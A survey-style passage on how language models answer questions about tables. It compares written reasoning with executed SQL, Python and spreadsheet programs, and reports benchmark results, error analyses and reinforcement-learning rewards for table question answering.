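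A model that miscounts 17 rows as 16 can still answer a multiple-choice question correctly if the options are 12, 17, 23 and 31, because 17 is the closest option. Belkhiter and colleagues asked their questions both as multiple choice with four options and as open questions with written answers. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.983 on the first form and 0.599 on the second. The two scores are not fully comparable, because GPT-4o mini graded the written answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and its grades agreed only moderately with those of experts (a correlation of 0.51). Most models with at least 4 billion parameters scored 0.94 or more on multiple choice, which left little room to tell them apart.

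The high scores on *TeleTables* call for the same caution. *TeleTables* uses multiple choice, and it kept a basic question only if a language model had chosen the intended answer in at least three of four attempts. This filter removes faulty questions, but also those that are merely difficult.

An overall score depends on how many questions of each kind a test contains. Simple lookups make up 37% of the questions in *FinSheet-Bench*, while counting makes up 9% and complex aggregation less than 5%. The three best models average 81% on this mix. If all seven kinds had equal weight, the same answers would average 75%. On counting questions alone, the average is 67%.

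WikiTableQuestions and TabFact also mix operations, and their usual scores don't show which ones a model gets wrong. *Evolving from Lessons* (2026) presents new versions of both test sets in which each question is labeled by operation, with help from GPT-5. With these labels, a researcher can report lookups and counts separately, so a gain on lookups isn't mistaken for better counting.

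## How program-based methods work

In program-based methods, the model writes a program and an executor does the counting, which Claude Opus 4.7 and the other models scored above had to do themselves. These methods differ in how the model learns to translate questions into programs, how much of the intermediate results it has access to, and what it can do when a condition has no equivalent in code.

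### From words to columns, values and operations

Consider the question "Which home match drew the most people?" The model has to recognise that "home" is a value in the venue column and that "the most people" means the largest value in the attendance column. It also has to choose a way to identify a match, such as the opponent's name, and to realise that "drew" has nothing to do with a drawn match here. A correct SQL query puts these decisions into one line:

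```sql
SELECT opponent FROM matches WHERE venue = 'home' ORDER BY attendance DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The executor does the rest:

| Part of the query | Operation | Intermediate result |
|---|---|---|
| `FROM matches` | open the table | all 6 rows |
| `WHERE venue = 'home'` | keep the home matches | Leeds 21,400; Derby 24,100; Stoke 19,700; Cardiff 22,600 |
| `ORDER BY attendance DESC` | sort, largest first | Derby 24,100; Cardiff 22,600; Leeds 21,400; Stoke 19,700 |
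| `LIMIT 1` | keep the top row | Derby 24,100 |
| `SELECT opponent` | read the opponent | Derby |

The same steps in pandas, a Python library for working with tables, are:

```python
is_home = matches["venue"] == "home"
home = matches[is_home]
row = home["attendance"].idxmax()
answer = home.loc[row, "opponent"]
```

The first line gives True, False, True, True, False, True. The second keeps the rows marked True, which are rows 0, 2, 3 and 5 because pandas starts numbering at 0. The third finds the row with the largest attendance, row 2, and the fourth reads "Derby" from it.

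### Why a larger table doesn't need a longer program

Both programs refer to whole columns by name and contain no attendance figures, so they would be the same for 6 rows or 6 million. The executor has more rows to check in the larger table, but the model writes the same few dozen tokens.

A model that writes a program needs to read only the column names and enough rows to see how the values are written. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, put only three rows in the prompt, whatever the size of the table. They tested this on tables enlarged to 100, 200 and 500 rows. As the tables grew, the accuracy of their program-based system, Binder, fell only slightly. The accuracy of direct answers fell sharply, partly because the largest tables did not fit in the model's input and lost some of their rows.

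Three rows are enough for the match table because they happen to include both venues and all three results. In a longer table, a rare value such as "neutral ground" might be missing from the rows the model receives, so the model would have to guess its spelling.

The program also stays short only if it doesn't contain the data. When Ríos-García and colleagues tested models with Python, the models had to copy each list into their code, so the program got longer as the list did.

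### Semantic parsing: learning from answers alone

Semantic parsing translates ordinary language into a formal expression that a computer can execute. A parser can be trained on questions paired with correct expressions, but experts have to write the expressions. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, trained one with only questions and answers. To do this, they created WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions that crowd workers wrote about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. The test tables did not appear in training, so the parser had to handle new column names.

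Their system answers a question in four steps:

1. It converts the table into a graph. Each row is a node, with a labelled edge for each column leading to the row's cell. Further edges connect each row to the next one and interpret cells as numbers or dates.
2. It builds candidate expressions, starting with small ones and combining them. Values such as "home" must come from the question, but the system can add any column or operation, because a question about attendance may never use that word.
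3. It scores the candidates and discards the weak ones as it goes, keeping at most 200 of each type and size. It also removes pointless expressions, such as an argmax over a single row.
4. It executes the expression with the highest score.

For the question about the largest home crowd, the right expression is:

```
R[Opponent].argmax(Venue.home, λx[Attendance.Number.x])
```

`Venue.home` is the set of rows whose venue is "home". The λ (lambda) part links each row to its attendance as a number, `argmax` picks the row with the largest number, and `R[Opponent]` reads the opponent in that row.

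The score depends on a list of features, φ, most of which are simple yes-or-no facts about the question and the expression together. One feature might be that the question contains "most" and the expression contains `argmax`. Each feature has a weight in θ, and the probability of expression *z* for question *x* is proportional to

exp(θ · φ(*x*, *z*)).

Training adjusts the weights. Since nobody has marked the correct expression, the training objective adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that return the correct answer *y*:

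*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*), over every *z* whose result is *y*.

Suppose the question is how many home matches the club won, and the system has three candidates:

| Expression | Meaning | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count(Venue.home ⊓ Result.win)` | home wins | 2 | 0.2 |
| `count(Venue.away)` | away matches | 2 | 0.1 |
| `count(Venue.home)` | home matches | 4 | 0.7 |

The correct answer, 2, has a total probability of 0.3. Training raises this by shifting probability away from the third expression, which makes both the correct expression and the spurious count of away matches more likely. Only other examples can distinguish the two. In a table with five away matches and two home wins, counting away matches gives the wrong answer, so the features that favoured it lose weight.

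The system answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly. At least one candidate returned the right answer for 76.6% of the questions, but many of those candidates were spurious. Pasupat and Liang wrote correct expressions by hand for a sample of 200 questions and found that the system had generated the correct one for only 53.5% of them, so finding the right program was as much of a problem as choosing it.

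The score also depended on which operations were available. On development data, a version limited to lookups scored 10.6%. Adding counts raised this to 23.6%, adding superlatives such as argmax raised it to 30.7%, and the full set of operations reached 37.0%. The Latent Program Algorithm later used a similar search and ranking to check the statements in TabFact.

### Text-to-SQL and prompted programs

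Text-to-SQL is semantic parsing with SQL as the formal language. By 2022, language models had been trained on so much code that they could write SQL after a few examples in the prompt, without searching through hand-built rules. Cheng and colleagues tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. On WikiTableQuestions, Codex scored 61.1% by writing SQL and 48.7% by answering directly. On 2,000 TabFact statements, it scored 80.7% with SQL and 72.6% with direct answers.

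Two other methods from 2022, PAL (short for program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts, did the same with Python. The prompt contains a few questions with Python programs that solve them. The model writes a program for the new question, and an interpreter runs it. The lines of code take the place of the sentences in written reasoning, so the model still plans the calculation step by step but doesn't have to work out the result of each step. For the average home attendance, it could write:

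```python
home_attendances = [21400, 24100, 19700, 22600]
answer = sum(home_attendances) / len(home_attendances)
```

The interpreter returns 21,950. Here the model selected and copied the four cells itself, so only the arithmetic is protected from the model's mistakes. If the interpreter can also read the stored table, the program can select the rows by venue instead.

A program needs values in a form it can use. If the attendances are stored as text rather than numbers, for example, a descending sort puts "9,800" above "24,100", because it compares the first characters and 9 comes after 2. *ProgramTab* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American football season whose result column contains entries such as "w 27-20". Before SQL can count the wins, something has to separate the "w" from the score.

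ProgramTab divides this work between two languages:

1. An embedding model, which measures how similar texts are in meaning, ranks the rows by their relevance to the question. The ten best serve as examples in the prompts.
2. The language model chooses the relevant columns.
3. It writes Python code that puts each column into a consistent format, sets its data type and, if necessary, adds a new column, such as one for the "w" or "l".
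4. It breaks the question into smaller questions, writes SQL for each of them and combines these into a final query.
5. After the query has run, the model reads the result and writes the answer.

The Python and SQL run on every row of the table, not just the ten example rows. If the code returns an error, the system tries again, up to five times. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProgramTab scored 70.3% on WikiTableQuestions. Without the Python cleaning, its score fell by 10.9 percentage points to 59.4% on WikiTableQuestions, but by only 4.3 points on TabFact. Without the smaller questions, its WikiTableQuestions score fell by 5.3 points.

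On WikiTableQuestions tables of more than 4,000 tokens, ProgramTab scored 68.0%, almost as high as its overall score. The newest models Guo and colleagues tested date from 2024, so current models may need less help with untidy cells.

### Working in steps

A model that writes a complete query has to plan everything before it receives any result. Chain-of-Table (2024) lets it plan one operation at a time, using a fixed list of operations such as selecting rows, sorting and grouping:

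1. The model reads the question, the current table and the operations so far, and chooses the next operation or decides to stop.
2. It supplies the details, such as which rows to keep.
3. Software carries out the operation, and the new table replaces the old one.
4. When the model decides to stop, it reads the answer from the last table.

For the question about the largest home crowd, the first operation would reduce the table to the four home matches. The second would sort them by attendance, and the model would then read "Derby" from the top row. Each step is simple, but Guo and colleagues count up to 25 model outputs per question for Chain-of-Table, compared with 4 for ProgramTab.

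Agents have more freedom because they can write any code, read its output or error message, and decide what to do next. *SheetBrain* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for spreadsheets. Its model first reads a preview of up to 10,000 tokens, then writes a summary of the layout and notes on the question. In one spreadsheet about customer service chats, each employee's data filled a block of several rows without an ordinary header. The model noted this in its summary so that the program would go through the file block by block.

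The agent then writes Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment where variables persist from one piece of code to the next. It might load the sheet, print a few rows, correct a column name after an error and then compute an average. Finally, a separate prompt has the model check the question, the code and the answer against each other. If it finds a problem, the agent gets the criticism and tries again.

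Wang and colleagues tested the agent, with GPT-4.1 as its model, on 69 difficult spreadsheet tasks they had chosen. It scored 79.1% with the sandbox and 65.1% when it requested each operation through a structured message and received the output as text. The scores differ because of where the data goes. In the sandbox, a filtered table of 100,000 rows can stay in a variable, and the next line of code can average it. With structured messages, the rows go back into the model's input, where they may not fit, and the model has to average them itself.

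On the 20 tasks about large sheets, GPT-4.1 solved 1 by itself and 11 as part of the agent. The preview and the final check contributed less. Leaving out either one lowered the score on the 61 question-answering tasks from 80.3% to 77.0%, a difference of two questions. Leaving out both lowered it by four questions. The choice of tasks may favor the agent, because Wang and colleagues chose ones that were hard for existing systems such as ChatGPT.

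### Programs that call a model

Some conditions depend on knowledge that the table doesn't contain. One example is the question "What was the total attendance at home matches against clubs from the English Midlands?" No column gives the opponent's region, so SQL alone cannot select the rows. A language model can identify Derby as a Midlands club, but it may add up the attendances incorrectly.

Binder, the system by Cheng and colleagues, allows a query to contain a call to a language model. In a slightly simplified form of its notation, the query is:

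```sql
SELECT SUM(attendance) FROM matches
WHERE venue = 'home' AND f("From the English Midlands?"; opponent) = 'yes';
```

The function *f* sends the question in quotation marks and the opponent column to the model, which returns a new column:

| Opponent | Venue | From the English Midlands? | Attendance | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | home | no | 21,400 | no |
| Hull | away | no | 18,900 | no |
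| Derby | home | yes | 24,100 | yes |
| Stoke | home | yes | 19,700 | yes |
| Luton | away | no | 10,200 | no |
| Cardiff | home | no | 22,600 | no |

The rest is ordinary SQL. The database keeps the rows for Derby and Stoke and adds 24,100 and 19,700 to get 43,800. A second kind of call returns a single value instead of a column, for questions such as which shirt in a list would suit a formal event best.

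The same language model writes the query and answers the calls. Its prompt includes 14 examples of questions with Binder queries, from which it has to learn when a call is necessary. It writes 20 queries for each question, and the most common result becomes the answer.

Binder scored 64.6% on WikiTableQuestions, 3.5 points more than Codex with plain SQL. As expected, the gain was larger on the questions that have no SQL translation in an earlier set of annotations, which make up about a fifth of the total. On those questions in the development data, Binder scored 41.3% and plain SQL scored 31.2%. But direct answering scored 40.3%, so calling a model from a query was hardly better than giving it the whole problem. Binder's advantage over direct answering came mainly from the other questions, where it scored 71.8% against 53.4%.

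A query that calls a model loses some advantages of a plain query. Its text stays the same length as the table grows, but the model has to evaluate more values.

*Recursive Language Models* extends this idea from table columns to long texts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, give the model a Python session in which the whole input is the value of a variable. The procedure is a loop:

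1. The model receives only a short description of the input, including its length and its first few words.
2. It writes code, which can search the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece.
3. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The model receives only the beginning of any printed output.
4. The model writes more code, until it sets a variable named `Final`. The value of that variable is the answer.

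Step 2 makes it possible to call a model thousands of times with a few lines of code. To count the spam in a collection of messages, as in Oolong, the code could be:

```python
labels = [ask_model("Spam? Answer yes or no: " + m) for m in messages]
Final = labels.count("yes")
```

Python does the counting, and each call to the model covers one message. In the experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5 mini answered the calls. Zhang and colleagues used 50 Oolong questions about collections of 131,000 tokens. They also used 20 new questions, called OOLONG-Pairs, that ask for a list of all pairs of entries meeting some condition. The OOLONG-Pairs score combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed.

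| Method | Oolong | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 writes code without model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 writes code with model calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On Oolong, code without model calls did worse than having the model read the text. The text doesn't state the labels, so the code had to assign them by keyword, and an exact count doesn't help much when the labels are wrong. On the pairs task, code helped even without model calls, because a loop can go through every pair and build a long list that a model answering in text would have to write out item by item.

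The method depends on the model's ability to write code. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, improved from 36.0 to 48.0 on Oolong but made more syntax errors than GPT-5. When the model could also write code and make further calls within each call, its score fell to 26.0. Costs are also less predictable, because a program can start far more calls than necessary. On Oolong, the average cost per question for GPT-5 rose from $0.14 to $0.43.

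A later variant, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), also stores the text as a variable but doesn't require programs to call a model. It focuses on choosing the best of several candidate programs.

### Training with rewards from execution

An executor can also help train a model. The model writes a program, the executor runs it, and software compares the result with the known answer. Reinforcement learning then makes programs that earn a high reward more likely. Pasupat and Liang also used known answers to train their parser, but it chose among expressions built by fixed rules, whereas a language model can write any program.

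*Table-r1* (Jin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to improve models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. (Its model is unrelated to Table-R1-Zero-7B, which Yang and colleagues examined for data referencing errors.) Small models can often write a correct program, but not reliably. In one test, a single program was correct for 47.5% of the questions, while at least one of 16 programs was correct for 73.5%.

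Before the reinforcement learning, Jin and colleagues trained the models in two other ways. First, they gave a model a table and an altered copy, for example with two rows swapped, and trained it to write a program that turns one into the other. Software can produce these exercises without human labels, and they teach a model to refer to headers correctly. They then trained the models on reasoning and programs written by a much larger model.

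In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several responses to the same question. Each response can earn a reward of up to 1.5 for a correct answer and up to 0.75 for code that compiles, with smaller adjustments for following the required format. Very short programs are penalized, as are text answers to questions that need a program.

The training method, called GRPO, compares each reward *R* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

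*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ.

If four responses get rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Their values of *A* are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

The table compares the untrained models with the fully trained ones. HiTab and AIT-QA consist of questions about tables with hierarchical headers.

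| Test set | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 63.5% → 76.5% | 55.3% → 74.3% |
| TabFact | 76.0% → 85.3% | 65.2% → 84.4% |
| HiTab | 62.7% → 76.7% | 49.2% → 74.2% |
| AIT-QA | 55.5% → 89.9% | 48.8% → 86.5% |

Reinforcement learning added only 4.8 of the 13 points gained, since the Qwen model reached 71.7% on WikiTableQuestions without it. This training seems to have made the model more reliable rather than able to solve new problems. After Qwen had learned from the larger model's programs, reinforcement learning raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered the share of questions it could solve in 16 attempts. The gain on AIT-QA may be inflated, because Jin and colleagues split that dataset by question, which lets the same table appear in both training and testing.

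Jin and colleagues also compared programs with text in two large models without extra training, and found that the better choice depended on the table's layout:

| Test set | Layout | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, program | DeepSeek-V3, text | DeepSeek-V3, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | flat | 63.2% | 74.3% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| TabFact | flat | 87.6% | 88.1% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| HiTab | hierarchical | 82.4% | 76.4% | 85.3% | 77.0% |
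| AIT-QA | hierarchical | 88.5% | 86.8% | 91.7% | 87.0% |

A flat table has one header per column, so a program can refer to "attendance" and get the right cells. In a hierarchical table, the heading "home" might span three columns called "wins", "draws" and "losses", with the same three names again under "away". The name "wins" refers to two columns, so the program has to combine both levels of the header to find the right one. Table-r1 allows a model to answer in text when that seems better, but after training the model still chose a program for 91% of the HiTab questions.

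Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Fortune*, avoid part of this problem by training models to write spreadsheet formulas. Formulas refer to cells by position, so they work on a grid of any layout. If the match table occupies columns A to D, with headers in row 1, this formula counts the home wins:

```
=COUNTIFS(B2:B7, "home", C2:C7, "win")
```

The reward is 1 if the formula returns the correct answer, 0.2 if it runs but returns something else, and 0 if it doesn't run. The formula above would earn 1. `=COUNTIF(B2:B7, "home")` returns 4 and would earn 0.2, and a formula with a missing bracket would earn 0. The small reward for a working formula gives the model something to learn from before it can find correct answers. But `=COUNTIF(B2:B7, "away")` would also earn 1, since it returns 2. This reward therefore has the same weakness that training on answers had in 2015.

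Cao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation, in which the model learns from examples written by GPT-4o. These are the average scores for formulas on seven test sets:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.1% | 13.2% |
| imitation | 60.9% | 59.1% |
| reinforcement learning | 63.4% | 58.2% |
| imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 68.2% |

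The untrained models were poor at writing formulas, so much of the gain came from learning to write them at all. Training with rewards after imitation raised the scores by a further 8 to 9 points. Both trained models scored slightly higher with formulas than with text on HiTab, which weakens the rule that text suits hierarchical tables, although text remained better on AIT-QA.

In a separate comparison on four sets of flat tables, formulas scored 64.2%, Python 64.0% and SQL 55.6% after reinforcement learning. Most of SQL's deficit came from the financial calculations in FinQA.

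All these rewards depend on the final answer, which gives no indication of where a long series of operations went wrong. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards*, describe a Chain-of-Table run that found the right rows but continued to apply operations and ended with 7 instead of 4. Their reward, TabROUGE, scores the table after every operation without using the correct answer. It writes the table out as text in the form "venue is home" and computes

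LCS(question, table text) / length of the table text,

where LCS is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

For "How many home matches did the club win", the text of the full match table has 72 words. It shares "home" and "win" with the question, for a score of 2/72, or 0.03. Keeping only the two home wins shortens the text to 24 words and raises the score to 0.08. Keeping only the venue and result columns of those rows leaves 12 words and a score of 0.17. The reward is therefore higher for tables without irrelevant parts. But if the next operation counts the rows, the resulting table reads "count is 2" and scores 0, although it contains the answer. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the score undervalues derived results, and use it to compare tables for the same question rather than to decide whether an answer is correct.

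In a small training experiment with GRPO, this reward raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three test sets from 31.6% to 59.0%. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 77.6% on WikiTableQuestions but only from 37.0% to 41.3% on MMTU, where training ran for half as many steps because long tables used up the available memory.

The starting score on WikiTableQuestions was unusually low. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 77% with ordinary written reasoning and no extra training. The reward may therefore have taught the model mainly to use the table operations without losing accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish that the reward made the model better at answering questions about tables.

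## Direct comparisons of written reasoning and executed programs

Researchers compare executed programs with written reasoning by having one model answer the same questions both ways. The results conflict, even for the same model. GPT-4o scored 20 percentage points higher with programs than with written reasoning in one test, and 9 points lower in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tables' length and tidiness, and in how much of the data the model had to copy into its program.

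### GPT-3.5 and transposed tables

*Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 in two ways on 837 questions from WikiTableQuestions. The model first reasoned step by step in prose before answering. In the second test, it had the table both in its prompt and in a Python session, where it could run code, read the output and try again, up to five times. It scored 59.5% in prose and 55.9% with Python, a difference of 30 questions.

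The researchers then rearranged the tables by shuffling the rows, transposing the table (turning rows into columns), or both. They also tested a procedure that restores the usual layout before the model answers.

| Layout | Prose | Python | Prose, repaired | Python, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 59.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| rows shuffled | 52.2% | 47.9% | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| transposed | 51.1% | 12.4% | 58.3% | 55.4% |
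| shuffled and transposed | 37.5% | 9.0% | 57.7% | 55.1% |

Python's score collapsed on transposed tables because pandas takes the first line of a table as its column names. The match table would begin like this after transposing:

```
Opponent | Leeds | Hull | Derby | Stoke | Luton | Cardiff
Venue    | home  | away | home  | home  | away  | home
```

The columns are now called "Opponent", "Leeds", "Hull" and so on, so `matches["Venue"]` raises an error. A model reasoning in prose can still connect the word "Venue" with the values next to it.

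When asked whether a table needed transposing, GPT-3.5 identified only 32.5% of the transposed tables. But when it was given just the first row and first column and asked which looked like headings, it chose correctly for 94.8% of them. The repair procedure uses this second question and transposes the table if the model picks the column. It then sorts the rows in an order the model suggests.

The repair raised Python's score on transposed tables by 43 points, so most of the loss came from a wrong assumption about the layout, which one extra question could correct. The drop after shuffling is harder to interpret because shuffling changes the correct answers to questions that depend on row order, such as which manufacturer comes last in the table.

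### Different mistakes

Liu and colleagues also examined 50 wrong answers that each method gave with the repair procedure in use. A few percent of these errors had causes such as faulty reference answers.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Prose | Python |
|---|---|---|
| misreading the table | 42% | counted as coding errors |
| incorrect code | – | 38% |
| right idea, wrong form of answer | 24% | 28% |
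| faulty or contradictory reasoning | 20% | 10% |
| trouble running the code | – | 12% |
| row order changed by the repair | 10% | 8% |

About a quarter of the errors in each group were in the form of the answer. In one case, the Python method correctly found that a racing team had the number 77 but gave it in a full sentence, which the exact-match scoring rejected. Such errors were about equally common in both groups, so they lower both scores without favouring either method much.

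The other errors are of different kinds. When reasoning in prose, the model had to count the Canadian finishers in a speed skating race. It listed eight rows, including four for skaters from other countries, and answered 8 instead of 4. Selecting rows by country in Python would have avoided this. When using Python, the model had to count the Dallas Cowboys' conference titles in the 1970s, and its code selected only the rows in which the team was exactly "Dallas Cowboys". It returned 3 instead of 5 because two of the rows had a dagger after the name, which a person reading the table would hardly notice.

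### Five answers of each kind

The two methods make different mistakes, so combining them can correct some errors. A common way to improve accuracy is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the most frequent answer is chosen. On the original tables, a vote among ten prose answers scored 66.4%, and a vote among ten Python answers scored 61.4%. A vote among five of each, which Liu and colleagues call mixed self-consistency, scored 73.1%. The mixed vote scored 72.4% with the full repair procedure. Every vote used ten answers, so the gain did not come from extra attempts.

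Liu and colleagues explain the gain by how widely the answers scatter. A method's attempts tend to agree when it suits the question and differ when it doesn't. Suppose the correct count is 17. Five programs might return 17, 17, 17, 17 and 12, while five attempts in prose might give 16, 17, 18, 16 and 15. In the combined vote, 17 gets five votes and 16 gets two. Ten attempts in prose with the same spread would give 16 four votes and 17 two, so the wrong answer, 16, would win.

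Voting helps less when a method repeats the same mistake. If all five programs had overlooked the daggers, the wrong answer of 3 would have had five votes, and all five prose attempts would have had to answer 5 just to tie.

The researchers tried every mix of ten answers, from all prose to all Python, and an even split had the highest average score. They also tried a method that required less computation, in which the model received one answer of each kind and chose between them. It scored 64.2%, about the same as a vote among ten answers of one kind. On the complete test set, mixed self-consistency reached 73.6%, the best result at the time.

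### Prose ahead with GPT-4o

The gap between written reasoning and programs widened with a stronger model. In *TableMaster*, Cao and Liu (2025) tested three OpenAI models on all 4,344 test questions in WikiTableQuestions. GPT-4o scored 73.1% with direct answers, 84.0% with written reasoning and 74.6% with programs. The gap was much smaller on TabFact, with 91.9% for written reasoning and 90.0% for programs.

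Execution should help most with counting and arithmetic, so Cao and Liu used o1, an early reasoning model, to sort the questions into 2,692 that require calculation and 1,652 that do not. They also tested a third method, in which the model writes a plan in prose, without giving the answer, and then writes the program.

| Model | Calculation needed | Prose | Program | Plan, then program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
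| GPT-4o | yes | 81.2% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | no | 88.6% | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | yes | 67.5% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 81.9% | 62.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 52.3% | 43.3% | 59.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no | 72.4% | 61.8% | 66.7% |

GPT-4o scored almost 7 points higher with written reasoning than with programs, even on questions that require calculation. But its programs scored practically the same whether or not a question required calculation, while its written reasoning scored 7 points lower when it did. We would expect this if execution removed most calculation errors but the programs failed for other reasons, such as selecting the wrong cells. GPT-4o mini shows the same pattern. GPT-3.5's programs did much worse on calculation questions, perhaps because those questions need more complicated code.

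The programs lost partly because the tables in the test were short. Most tables in WikiTableQuestions have fewer than 20 rows, and about 10 is most common. Mistakes in a written list build up with the number of rows, so executing a program has little advantage on tables this short.

The cells are also untidy, as the daggers show. To test the effect of this, Cao and Liu had o1 rewrite the tables in inconsistent formats while keeping the facts the same. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 31.8% with programs and by 20.5% with written reasoning. Part of the drop reflects the layout effect described earlier, because the procedure also transposed about half of the tables.

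Finally, the programs were written using Program of Thought, a method in which the model writes the whole program before it sees any output, so it cannot print a column, notice the daggers and change the condition. Even a plan in prose raised the programs' overall score by 2 points for GPT-4o, 7 for GPT-4o mini and 12 for GPT-3.5. With a plan, GPT-3.5's programs overtook its written reasoning on calculation questions.

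The size of the gap also depends on how well the model answers in text. In Jin and colleagues' comparison of flat and hierarchical tables, GPT-4o's programs scored almost the same on WikiTableQuestions as in Cao and Liu's test, but its text answers scored much lower, so programs did better than text. The 21-point difference between the two text scores must come from the prompts, the scoring or the model version. Poor prompts for text answers can therefore exaggerate the benefit of running programs.

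### The same facts in columns and in sentences

*Same Content, Different Representations* measures the effect of format more directly by pairing each question with two versions of the same table. The structured version gives every fact its own column. In the semi-structured version, software has merged several columns into one column of sentences. The row for Derby might change from "Derby, home, draw, 24,100" to "Derby" followed by "The home match ended in a draw before a crowd of 24,100." A query with the condition `venue = 'home'` would then have no venue column to search.

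The study compares plain models with two systems that write SQL and two hybrids that divide the work between SQL and a language model. XiYan, one of the SQL systems, uses GPT-4o to generate several candidate queries and choose among them. H-STAR, one of the hybrids, extracts the relevant rows and columns, then sends numerical questions to SQL and other questions to the model. Weaver, the other hybrid, plans a series of steps and assigns each to SQL or the model. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 96 of 100.

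| System | Type | Structured | Semi-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | plain model | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | plain model | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | plain model | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Basic text-to-SQL | SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| XiYan | SQL | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| H-STAR | hybrid | 49.5% | 47.1% |
| Weaver | hybrid | 62.2% | 57.7% |

The two SQL systems lost 30 and 45 points when facts were moved from columns into sentences, while no other system lost more than 5. For example, both SQL systems correctly listed the ten suppliers with the highest account balances when the balances had their own column. When the balances were inside sentences, the queries returned wrong results or failed because they referred to a column that no longer existed.

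SQL had the advantage on long tables and difficult questions. The next comparison combines both formats and defines long tables as those with at least 100 rows. Multi-step questions involve operations such as filtering and aggregation.

| System | Short tables | Long tables | Lookups | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 28.0% | 72.6% | 36.2% |
| Basic text-to-SQL | 63.9% | 52.0% | 67.1% | 57.3% |
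| Weaver | 60.1% | 36.2% | 74.0% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o did better than basic text-to-SQL on lookups but scored 21 points lower on multi-step questions. Table width had a similar effect to table length. On structured tables with more than 20 columns, GPT-4o scored 27.9% and basic text-to-SQL scored 57.3%. A query uses only the few columns it needs, so the others do not affect its result.

These results probably overstate the advantage of SQL over written reasoning. The prompt told the plain models to return only the answer "with no explanation", so GPT-4o was answering directly. On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o scored 11 points higher with written reasoning than with direct answers. The instruction may matter less for Qwen3-235B, because the study used its thinking version, which reasons before it answers. In addition, more than half of the questions come from BIRD, a text-to-SQL test set, so they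 were designed to be answered with SQL.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that the study tested separately, did much better on short tables but had the same difficulty with long ones. On multi-step questions about structured tables, it scored 76.6% on short tables and 41.3% on long ones.

### Altered facts and larger tables

A model answering questions about a famous athlete may rely on facts it learned in training instead of the table. Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* with questions about athletes' medals, such as how old an athlete was at a particular win. Some questions used the original facts from Wikipedia, and others used counterfactual tables, in which the researchers had changed some facts.

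They compared written reasoning with two kinds of program. In the Python condition, the model read the table and copied the relevant values into its program. In the SQL condition, it received only the schema (the names and types of the columns and the links between tables), not the medal data. The SQL scores below are from prompts with examples chosen to resemble each question.

| Model | Method | Original facts | Altered facts | Small tables | Large tables |
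|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prose | 69.9% | 48.5% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | Python | 56.4% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | SQL | 71.6% | 68.7% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | prose | 66.5% | 55.8% | 77.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Python | 53.8% | 46.2% | 64.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | SQL | 65.3% | 65.1% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

GPT-4o did about equally well in prose and with SQL on the original facts, but scored 20 points higher with SQL on the altered ones. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the drop in its prose score to memorised facts. A query avoids this problem because the database returns whatever the table contains.

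Larger tables had a similar effect, although they averaged only 349 words, compared with 54 for the small ones. In one example, GPT-4o had to find the year in which a fencer won the most gold medals. Reasoning in prose, it picked 2020, the year of an Olympic victory. The SQL query counted the gold medals for each year and returned 2022, when the fencer won two.

Python did worse than prose in every column. An executor ran the program in both the Python and SQL conditions, but only the Python condition required the model to copy values from the table, so any omission or misreading carried over into the calculation.

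The test favours SQL in some respects, because the researchers had already converted the Wikipedia tables into a clean database and produced the reference answers with SQL queries. The results also depended on the examples in the prompt. With the same fixed examples for every question, GPT-4o's SQL score on the original facts fell to 65.2%, below its prose score, but SQL still led prose by 12 points on the altered facts.

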